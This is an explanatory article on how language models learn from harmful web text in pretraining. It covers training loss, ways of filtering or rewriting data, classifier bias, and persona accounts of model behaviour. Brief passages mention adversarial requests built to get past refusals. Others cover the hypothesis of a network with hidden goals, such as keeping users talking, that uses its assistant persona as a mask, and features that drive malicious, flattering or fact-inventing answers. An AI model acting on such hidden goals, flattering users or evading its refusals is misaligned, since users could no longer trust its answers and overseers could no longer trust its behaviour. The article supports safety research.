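# Language models and harmful text: learning about it versus learning to reproduce it

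## What does it mean to learn about harmful text without learning to reproduce it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, which includes fraud, abuse and incitement. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted pages from three large web collections and classed 2.1% to 4.1% of the content as toxic, meaning it promoted harm or gave instructions for it. Another 3.4% to 10.6% dealt with the same subjects neutrally or critically, such as a history of riots or a page that teaches office workers to spot cyberattacks.

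A model can learn about fraud from either kind of page, and its developers usually want it to learn some of this. A model that screens email or advises a worried customer has to recognise a fraudulent message and explain the trick, but its developers do not want it to write such messages for whoever asks. Whether a model can learn to recognise and explain these messages without learning to write them on request depends on how training works and what a single document contributes to it.

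### Next-token prediction

Software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

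Training applies the same prediction to text that already exists. At each position there is a penalty, the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. For a document of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the total is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

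An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this total. Jurafsky and Martin divide the total by T to get an average, which doesn't affect what follows. Barolo describes the loss as the model's surprise at its data, which training reduces.

The training formula has no term for truth or decency, so an insult and the date of a battle both count simply as tokens to predict. A model therefore learns a great deal from prediction, including things that nobody chose to teach it. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, it can learn from completing sentences that roses and peonies are flowers and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. From enough sentences like "The professor said that he", it can also learn the stereotype that professors are men.

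### From pretraining to post-training

Before training starts, developers collect and clean the data, often with filters meant to reduce harmful content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They then pretrain the model on the prediction task described above. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it takes weeks or months. Some developers finish it on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test models at this stage, calls this phase mid-training. The resulting model is called a base model.

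A base model continues text. Barolo notes that it treats even an instruction as something to continue, and that it reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. It does this because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so what it writes by default depends on what usually followed similar words. If a third of the documents that open in a certain way turn out to be scams, a well-trained base model will continue that opening as a scam about a third of the time. Given an opening that looks like a recipe, it will still write a recipe.

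Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model first trains on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. It then trains on pairs of responses that people have ranked. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks how to embezzle money, and one response declines while the other starts with fake expense reports. Training makes the first response more probable relative to the second.

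Post-training makes harmful text less likely, but it may not remove the model's ability to produce it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this as "Alignment is not unlearning." *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effects of post-training often reach only the first few tokens of a response, and that later training can erode them even when the data is harmless. This is why researchers are interested in changing the pretraining data.

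### What one scam email teaches

Take an invented email:

> Dear customer, your parcel is waiting at our depot. Please pay the £1.99 redelivery fee within 24 hours using the link below, or we will return it to the sender.

There is no parcel, and the link leads to a page that collects card numbers. A model trained on this email could learn its facts, its voice and its stance. The facts are that messages of this kind ask for a small sum, set a short deadline and include a link. The voice is that of a brisk, courteous company. The stance is the attitude the text takes to what it describes, and this email presents the demand for money as legitimate business.

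The training loss does not distinguish between facts, voice and stance. Training raises the probability of "fee" after "redelivery" in the same way that it raises the probability of "customer" after "Dear". People draw the distinction when they analyse the text, and only experiments can show whether the trained network also stores the three separately.

The most useful fact about the email, that it is a fraud, appears nowhere in it. A model could become very good at predicting such messages without connecting them to the word "scam". It has to learn that connection from other documents, such as news reports or consumer advice.

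### Knowledge, capability and propensity

"The model has learned about scams" can mean several things, and they call for different tests.

The relevant test of whether a model knows about harmful text is whether it can classify it. Jurafsky and Martin describe a way to classify text using only next-token probabilities, which is easy to apply to fraudulent emails. We can give the model an email followed by "This message is" and compare the probabilities of "fraudulent" and "genuine" as the next word. Repeating this for a few hundred real and fake emails gives the model's accuracy.

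A model has the capability to write scam emails if it can produce a working one when asked. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. One could test propensity by asking for an ordinary notice about a late parcel and counting how often the model invents a fee. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the tasks a model can complete (capabilities) and the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them (propensities).

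In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use different curves for capabilities and propensities. More capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, so they model that chance as a rising curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θ the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the curve is, up to a scaling factor, a product of two logistic functions, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), which is high only between the limits b₁ and b₂. Caution about fraud fits this shape well, because a model with too little of it writes the scam, and one with too much refuses to help a bank write a warning to its customers.

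Most experiments on harmful training text use a cruder measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, plain or adversarial, that a model complies with. Lower is safer. Adversarial requests are worded to get past a model's refusals. Base models do not follow requests, so Maini and colleagues converted lists of harmful requests into unfinished passages and measured how often a model completed them. Sam and colleagues use the same method after pretraining, after post-training, and again after further training on school mathematics, to see whether the safe behaviour lasts.

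The attack success rate mixes capability with propensity. A model may score low because it declines to write the scam or because it writes too badly to deceive anyone. This matters when comparing training data, because a treatment that merely made the model worse at writing would appear to make it safer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the same criticism of propensity tests in general, which often mix a tendency with ability or with the effects of refusal training. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to use tools they should leave alone, found that safe behaviour was largely independent of general capability.

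The most direct evidence that a model can keep its knowledge of harmful text while losing the ability to produce it comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would raise a model's loss on harmful responses. Excluding the weights that ordinary tasks also need, they then zeroed those with the largest estimated effect, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total. The models largely stopped producing usable harmful answers, and with refusal disabled as well, they often produced incoherent text. They could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although they sometimes began refusing even those questions and the researchers had to bypass the refusals. Training on harmful examples afterwards restored much of the lost ability, which suggests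 that most of the knowledge had been there throughout.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise harm without being able to produce it, but weaker evidence about training data. The models had already gone through ordinary pretraining and post-training before anyone changed their weights, and the separation was much less marked in base models. In one series of checkpoints that Orgad and colleagues followed from pretraining onwards, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only once the model trained on ranked responses, so next-token prediction alone does not seem to produce it. By contrast, Jurafsky and Martin report from earlier work that models trained on data without toxic text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity, which means that knowledge and inclination fell together.

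### Four things to do with the email

A developer who finds the parcel email in a training set has four main options.

| Treatment | What the training data then contain |
|---|---|
| Keep | The email as it stands |
| Delete | Nothing |
| Rewrite | "Fraudsters send messages claiming that a parcel is waiting and demand a small redelivery fee within a day. The link leads to a false payment page that collects card numbers. Check with the delivery firm before you pay." |
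| Mark | "The following message is a scam", and then the email unchanged |

If a scam email stays in the training data, the model can learn everything about it, including its wording and manner, except that it is a scam. One copy will have little effect, but thousands will make the model more likely to follow "your parcel is waiting" with a demand for money.

The usual remedy is to delete harmful text from the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using automated filters to remove sexual and other "not safe for work" material from the pretraining data and to scrub sensitive personal information. A model learns nothing from a deleted email, but it may learn the same things from copies that the filter missed or from newspaper reports. This particular email also has the same voice as a genuine delivery notice and almost the same wording. A model that has trained on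 honest notices, and knows in a general way what fraud is, can probably write the scam without having seen one. Deletion can lower the model's propensity to write such scams, but it is unlikely to reduce its capability much.

Rewriting keeps the small sum, the deadline and the link. It adds the fact that the original lacked and replaces the company's voice with that of a consumer adviser who condemns the practice. It loses the exact wording, which might make the model a little worse at spotting real examples. It can also lose facts. Maini and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite harmful web pages for their SafeLM models, print an example in which a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The rewrite opens with a postcard "from a long time ago", and the passage they show omits the place and the year, so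 it is worth checking how much information a rewrite preserves.

A marked email stays in the training data word for word, and the loss still covers every word. The model therefore learns the email's wording and voice, but as text that follows a warning. This is meant to keep the scam improbable when there is no warning. Maini and colleagues use a special token as the mark and insert it at 5% of positions throughout the harmful passage. The model then also learns to predict the token after harmful words, which is a form of classification. During generation, a program can check the token's probability and discard continuations where it is high.

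### The argument for rewriting, and two doubts

Rewriting harmful documents is meant to avoid the weaknesses of post-training and deletion. Post-training comes late and may only hide what pretraining taught. Deletion removes the knowledge along with the bad example, and Maini and colleagues argue that a model never trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. If a base model's output resembles its training text, a model trained on text about parcel fraud that mostly warns against it should tend to produce warnings. Sam and colleagues describe the aim as a model that "knows about" the topic but is trained on text that discourages acting on it.

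All of this assumes that the model will learn the rewrite's attitude as well as its facts, and the attitude is less certain. The warning in the table can also be read as instructions: claim that a parcel is waiting, ask for a small fee, and set a deadline of a day. Someone who wants to commit the fraud could follow them, and so could a model that someone asks for help. A model trained to predict text also picks up associations whether or not the writer endorses them, as with the male professors. Many texts that say "parcel notices are often fraudulent" might strengthen the link between parcel notices and fraud more than they strengthen the disapproval, and so teach the model the behaviour they describe.

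The other doubt concerns harms that lie in the facts themselves. The trick in the parcel email is common knowledge, and the damage comes from sending the message, so changing the voice and stance fixes most of what is wrong with the text. But if a rewrite condemned a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous and kept every step, the danger would remain. Evidence from deleting training text suggests that these two kinds of harm behave differently in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without text related to biological threats, found that deletion kept the unwanted knowledge out and that the effect held up against later tampering. It also notes that deleting toxic text has not given comparable protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, and has sometimes left models easier to attack.

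## Can harmful text be told apart from text about harm?

Before developers can delete, rewrite or mark a harmful document, they have to find it. Nobody can read trillions of words, so developers use software to separate, for example, a parcel scam email from consumer advice that quotes it. The two share much of their vocabulary. If the software confuses them, developers will delete the warnings along with the scams, or mark the warnings as scams.

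### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker who says "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while one who says "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quoting someone, as in "Dan said 'bananas'", is also mention. These examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which traces the discussion back to the logicians Alfred Tarski (1931) and W. V. Quine (1940). In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson applied the distinction to irony, arguing that an ironic speaker mentions a thought to show an attitude towards it, without asserting it.

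Whole sentences work the same way. A fraudster who writes "your parcel is waiting" uses the sentence to deceive, while an adviser who writes "ignore any message saying your parcel is waiting" mentions it. Careful writers put quotation marks around a mention, but people online often leave them out, so readers have to work out from the rest of the text whether the writer is using the sentence or mentioning it.

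However, a mention need not express disapproval. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built a test for detectors of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One pair of test sentences translates as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". A logician could count both as mentions, since both talk about what somebody calls a woman, but the researchers label only the first misogynistic. A large language model given the test marked as borderline two sentence patterns that report a slur without condemning it. The use-mention distinction is therefore a helpful start for sorting training data, but much depends on the stance of the surrounding text.

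### Can language models make the distinction?

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether harmful text can be told apart from text about harm, using 1,826 pairs that each matched a hateful or false statement with counterspeech, a reply that challenges it. In one pair, the statement describes a Covid vaccine as an experimental gene therapy and the reply calls that claim inaccurate. The longest run of words shared by a pair averaged 3.4 words, so a detector that relied on telltale phrases would tend to treat the two texts alike.

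The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, the best of them, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The researchers then asked, as a moderator would, whether the text itself was hateful or false. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. GPT-4 was more likely to flag replies that it had misread as uses (16%) than those that it had classified correctly (5%).

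Quotation marks did not help GPT-4 recognize replies to misinformation. It flagged 25% of the replies that contained them and 10% of the others, probably because people quote word for word when the language is worst. It flagged replies that attacked a claim bluntly, with words like "fake" or "lying", less often than polite corrections.

GPT-4 made fewer errors when its prompt defined the distinction, gave worked examples and told it to reason step by step about whether the text used or mentioned the harmful words. The share of replies to hate speech that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, while the share of real hate speech that it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, wrongful flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. These models are now old, but the result suggests that much of the problem lay in what they had been asked to do.

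Newer evidence is mixed. In the Hinglish test, the large language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but it had helped write them, so its score is best treated as an upper bound. On pairs where both sentences contain the same slur, the best simple classifier labelled 93% of sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of pairs.

### Safe, topical and toxic

A filter for training data has to judge whole web pages, which are longer and more varied than replies on social media. Mendu and colleagues label each page as "toxic", "topical" or "safe", separately for each of five categories of harm. Topical pages are the neutral or critical ones described earlier, and safe pages have nothing to do with the harm.

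| Category | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests in the United States | Praise for terrorism |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Advice on how pornography affects relationships | A pornography site |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
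| Self-inflicted harm | Resources on suicide prevention | A pro-anorexia forum |

Two specialists independently labelled 491 pages under this scheme. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable for this kind of judgement. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reported an alpha of only 0.49 among people rating the toxicity of model-written text.

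Mendu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that makes GPT-4o apply the scheme, and ran it on a million pages from each of three collections. The estimates of toxic and topical text given earlier come from this run. Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web, had slightly more toxic pages than topical ones. In C4 and FineWeb, which others had already cleaned, topical pages outnumbered toxic ones by about three to one. No person checked the three million labels, so these estimates include the prompt's errors.

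They also trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels, because filtering a whole training set with GPT-4o would be expensive. The table gives both sets of scores for finding toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that get flagged.

| Category | GPT-4o prompt: precision, recall | HarmFormer: precision, recall |
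|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| All toxic pages | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The prompt's scores measure agreement with the specialists, on a small set that had only 12 toxic pages about self-harm. HarmFormer's scores measure agreement with the prompt, so its mistakes add to the prompt's. Both test sets also contained a far larger share of harmful pages than the web does, so precision would be lower on a raw crawl. The pattern across categories is still plausible. Pornography is easy to recognise by its vocabulary, but hate and ideology are harder because newspapers and propagandists write about the same people and events.

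### Why news reports cause false alarms

Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which relate a hateful statement or a violent incident without justifying it. Such a page may contain every word of the original insult. Often a short frame, such as the speaker's name and the verb "said", makes it harmless, and that frame may be several sentences away from the quotation. The GPT-4o prompt also misclassifies these pages, so HarmFormer was trained on labels that were unreliable for them.

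In FineWeb, 3.5% of pages were "topical" for hate and violence, meaning they reported on it, and 0.3% were toxic. A filter that wrongly removed one in ten of the topical pages would lose 0.35% of the collection, which is more than all the toxic pages in that category.

An older filter also confused harmful text with text about harm. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short "trigger phrases" summarizing views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each phrase to the opening of a document and used a language model to calculate log p(phrase | document). They removed documents that made the phrase likely, because such documents probably shared its outlook. But an essay that attacks a slogan can also make the slogan more likely to come next. When people checked the text that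 the method proposed to remove, 9.4% was harmful, 5.9% was counterspeech or neutral exposition, and 83% was harmless text of other kinds.

Social media posts are even harder to classify because so few are hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a classifier that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would be wrong on about 19 of every 20 tweets it flagged. The classifiers they tested misread quotations and mentions of hate, but ordinary swearing and aggression caused more errors. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones.

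Ranking tweets by score worked better than classifying each one as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for each language scored highest. A platform can have people review that small portion. A developer could also rewrite or mark it, which would damage the harmless text in it less than deleting it would.

### Whose text the filters remove

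Filters wrongly remove some kinds of text more often than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what was removed from C4 by a list of banned words that included "sex" and various slurs. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are estimates, because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects. Only about a third of the removed documents were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine or law, including debates on same-sex marriage.

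Replacing the word list with a trained classifier did not solve the problem. Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective, a toxicity classifier. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, starting from a harmless prompt, from 44% to 17%. But prediction loss rose more for text about women than about men, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. The models also became worse at predicting harmless text about these groups.

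Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect without changing the pretraining data in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. One method of steering the output doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled examples these methods use. Abusive comments often name minorities, and raters who do not know African American English tend to misjudge it as toxic, so a classifier learns to treat both mentions of minorities and African American English as signs of toxicity.

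Classifiers still made these mistakes in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation*. All five tended to flag counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, and they often treated words such as "black" as evidence of hate. The services differed greatly. On one set of online comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3%. Google's service also flagged 385 statements as toxic in a balanced set of 400 about Jewish people.

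How much of this bias reaches training data depends on the filter and its threshold. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. The three toxicity classifiers removed under 1% of mentions, far less than the share of minority-dialect text that the C4 word list removed. But one classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this gap came from mentions of pornographic performers, which a developer may well intend to remove. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful, with one flagging only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

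The bias therefore persists in widely used classifiers, although a cautious threshold can limit how much text is removed as a result. A developer who has a model rewrite flagged pages instead of deleting them would keep more of their subject matter, but could still lose the dialect, because the model would probably rewrite them in standard English.

### Cases that do not fit two classes

Better classifiers would still face texts on which careful people disagree, and irony is the most familiar example. A mathematician who posts "Of course, women can't do maths" may be mocking the idea, while someone else may post the same words and mean them. Readers can't tell which from the sentence alone, and a web crawl may have lost the author's name and the surrounding conversation. Welbl and colleagues list sarcasm among the things people rate differently.

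Sympathetic reporting is also difficult, because it can come close to admiring harm that it only mentions. A magazine profile of a fraudster, for example, might give no instructions but quote his messages, call them ingenious and say little about the victims. Gligorić and colleagues warn that writers can also rely on mention deliberately, to hide what they really think. A graded score, such as the 0 to 5 scale that Maini and colleagues use for their SafeLM data, can place such a page somewhere in the middle, but the developer still has to decide what to do with it.

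A news story that reprints an extremist's manifesto in full contains both harmful text and text about harm, and its label may depend on how the classifier divides up the page. HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens. If those come from the start of the page, they may include little beyond the journalist's introduction, and HarmFormer may label the page topical. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on long pages, they split each page into 500-character pieces and kept the highest score, which would probably get the same story labeled toxic. Either label is wrong for part of the page. If the introduction is 300 tokens and the manifesto is 10,000, about 97% of the text a model trains on from that page is the manifesto, so it makes more sense to label the passages separately than to label the whole page.

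## What does a model imitate when it trains on harmful text?

A model that trains on a news story containing an extremist's manifesto learns to predict both the journalist's sentences and the extremist's. Predicting them well requires tracking who wrote each one, and a model that does this could learn both voices and use each only where it fits. Training on the story therefore does not necessarily make the model sound like the extremist when someone asks it about politics.

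### How an opening identifies its author

Most documents have one author, whose beliefs and manner change little from the first line to the last. The opening is therefore evidence about who is writing, which in turn is evidence about what comes next. If a stands for a kind of author,

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(a | text so far) · p(next word | a, text so far), summed over all a.

The network need not contain this formula, but to reach the lowest loss its predictions have to come close to what the formula gives.

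Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Three types of author write equal shares of the articles. Type A authors list statements from one set, type B authors from another, and type O authors from both, even when the statements contradict each other. No article names its author. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. If an article opens with a statement from set A, the chance that a type A author wrote it is two in three. After five such statements the chance is 32 in 33, because a type O author would open only one article in 32 that way. A model that used those five statements would give a probability of 65/66 that the next one comes from set A, while a model that ignored authorship would give one half. If the next statement does come from set A, the first model's loss is about 0.015 and the second's is 0.69.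 Training reduces loss, so it pushes the model towards inferring the type of author.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type for 98% of new articles from the network's internal state after five statements, which is about the best accuracy possible with that many statements. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

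Real authors are harder to sort into types, but training still pushes a model to infer what they believe. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it, a model has to predict what else a person who believes this would believe, even though the belief is rare and false.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment that comes closer to stance. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable, and fixing its value high or low made the network write praise or complaints. The network learned to represent approval and disapproval because they help to predict a reviewer's words.

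### Models as simulators of many speakers

Researchers use the term "persona" for the kind of speaker that a model can imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a base model is a simulator. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critic's essay, summarises this as the idea that the model can imitate many sources of text and that later training only biases it towards one of them. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation is role-playing an agent that the prompt specifies. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, reports their view that this role-play accounts for much of what looks like goal-seeking.

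*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, combines these ideas into an account of how assistants come about. Pretraining gives the model a large repertoire of real and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A model that built its Assistant out of human characters might well write this, and it is hard to see why a developer would train for it.

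If the account is right, training on scam emails adds a fraudster to the characters a model can imitate without making the model itself a fraudster. The model imitates the fraudster when, for example, a prompt reads like the start of a scam or later training has rewarded fraudulent answers. Pretraining data would then affect both how well the model can imitate a fraudster and how readily it does so.

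Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme is what they call the operating system view, in which the network has no goals of its own and only runs the characters. At the other, an alien agent with its own goals uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, the network might have learned simple rules for switching between characters, and those rules could serve a goal that no character has, such as keeping the user talking.

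One of their own experiments is hard to explain if the model is a purely neutral simulator. They wrote a user's message announcing that a coin flip would decide the model's next task, either a problem about dice or help with poisoning a city's water, and had the model continue the message. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about equal chances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many such trials, its base model typically stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about the coin even though the user, not the Assistant, was speaking.

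Something similar happens in fiction. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with and without a character's persona at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories. Where the choices differed, the models were more cautious without the persona, and this default caution limited how far they went when playing the character. A post-trained model playing a fraudster may therefore be tamer than the fraudsters in its training data.

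Other critics doubt that the roles are interchangeable. *role playing vs self modelling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model could not play John F. Kennedy as stably as it plays an AI assistant, because users and programming tools keep confirming that it is an AI. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that models trained with reinforcement learning to solve hard problems develop routines for proposing and comparing answers, and these routines may have little to do with any character.

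Most of these objections concern post-trained models. The simulator account is strongest for base models, because pretraining rewards only prediction. These are also the models that harmful pretraining text affects directly. The account is still an idealisation for them, since they sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph in ways that no coherent author would.

### An insult in a post and in a quotation

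When a newspaper quotes an insult, the insult counts towards the training loss like any other words. The model therefore learns to produce the insult, but it learns to do so after words that introduce a quotation.

Suppose the phrase "They are nothing but" occurs 1,000 times in a training set, 200 times in hostile posts and 800 times in news reports that quote somebody. The next word is "vermin" 100 times, 80 in the posts and 20 in the reports. A model that matches these frequencies gives "vermin" a probability of 40% in a hostile post and 2.5% in a report. The average over all 1,000 occurrences is 10%.

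A developer then rewrites the 80 posts that contain the insult. The result depends on whether the rewrites paraphrase the insult ("the writer compares migrants to pests") or quote and criticise it.

| Training data | "Vermin" in hostile posts | "Vermin" in reports and rewrites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Rewrites paraphrase the insult | 0 of 120 (0%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 920 (2.2%) |
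| Rewrites quote the insult | 0 of 120 (0%) | 100 of 880 (11.4%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

If the rewrites quote the insult, it appears in the training data exactly as often as before, and its overall probability does not change. But it no longer occurs in a hostile voice, and it becomes more than four times as likely within a quotation. A developer who counted insults in the model's output without checking who was speaking might conclude that rewriting had achieved nothing.

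### What follows a hostile opening

A model trained on the rewritten set might still produce "vermin" after a hostile opening, although the table suggests there is no chance of this, because a network generalises from similar passages instead of storing a table. The 120 remaining posts are hostile and end in milder words, while the quotations contain "vermin" after the same four words. If a user types three angry sentences and "They are nothing but", the prompt is hostile like the posts and has no journalist's text around it. The model might continue with a milder insult, or with "vermin" as in the quotations. It might also treat the whole passage as a quotation, close it and add a disapproving comment.

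If the developer rewrites all 200 posts, such an opening never appears in training, so there is no frequency for the model to match. The training loss is then the same whatever the model would do after such an opening, and it doesn't directly shape that behavior.

Some hostile posts will escape the filter, and even a few can matter a great deal. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is hostile, and that a certain opening is 100,000 times as likely in a hostile document as in any other. By Bayes' rule, the odds are about 100 to 1 that a text with this opening is hostile. If rewriting removes 98% of the hostile documents, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. For an opening that is equally likely in hostile and other documents, the probability falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 50,000. Rewriting should therefore reduce the probability of hostile text most, proportionally,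 after harmless openings and least after hostile ones, unless the rewritten documents keep some hostile openings and continue them differently.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern with deletion. The researchers split 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to language models and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. They also trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents that were either all non-toxic or all toxic. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

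| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further trained on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Both the training text and the opening had large effects on toxicity. Training on non-toxic text cut toxicity by almost three quarters when there was no opening and by a third after a toxic one. Another model in the study, CTRL, takes a code that specifies the kind of page to write. With the Wikipedia code and no opening, it was much less toxic than the other models, but a toxic opening outweighed the code and brought its toxicity figure to 82%, close to theirs.

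Some harmless-looking openings led every model to toxic text, and Gehman and colleagues noticed that many of these contained an opening quotation mark. In web text, a quotation mark often introduces someone else's words, and people quote striking remarks. Since Perspective can also flag quoted insults, some of these continuations may have been the start of an ordinary news story. The models are also old, and none had the post-training of a modern assistant.

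### Traits as directions inside a network

More recently, researchers have looked for personas inside the network. At each layer, the activity for a token is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break h down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction d, a list of numbers as long as h. Adding αd to h while the model writes strengthens the feature if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. If the model's behaviour changes to match, the feature helps to cause that behaviour.

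Marks and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that used directions of this kind. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and strengthening it made the model's answers more malicious. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Chen and colleagues found directions for "evil", flattery and a tendency to invent facts, and both prompts and training data could move a model along them.

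Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kinds of text linked to features that make models give harmful answers. They found such features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the share of harmful answers to 62%. They then ran a million web pages through the models to see which ones activated these features most. Many were about villains, domination or coercion, often from blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered all sorts of subjects but shared a mocking tone.

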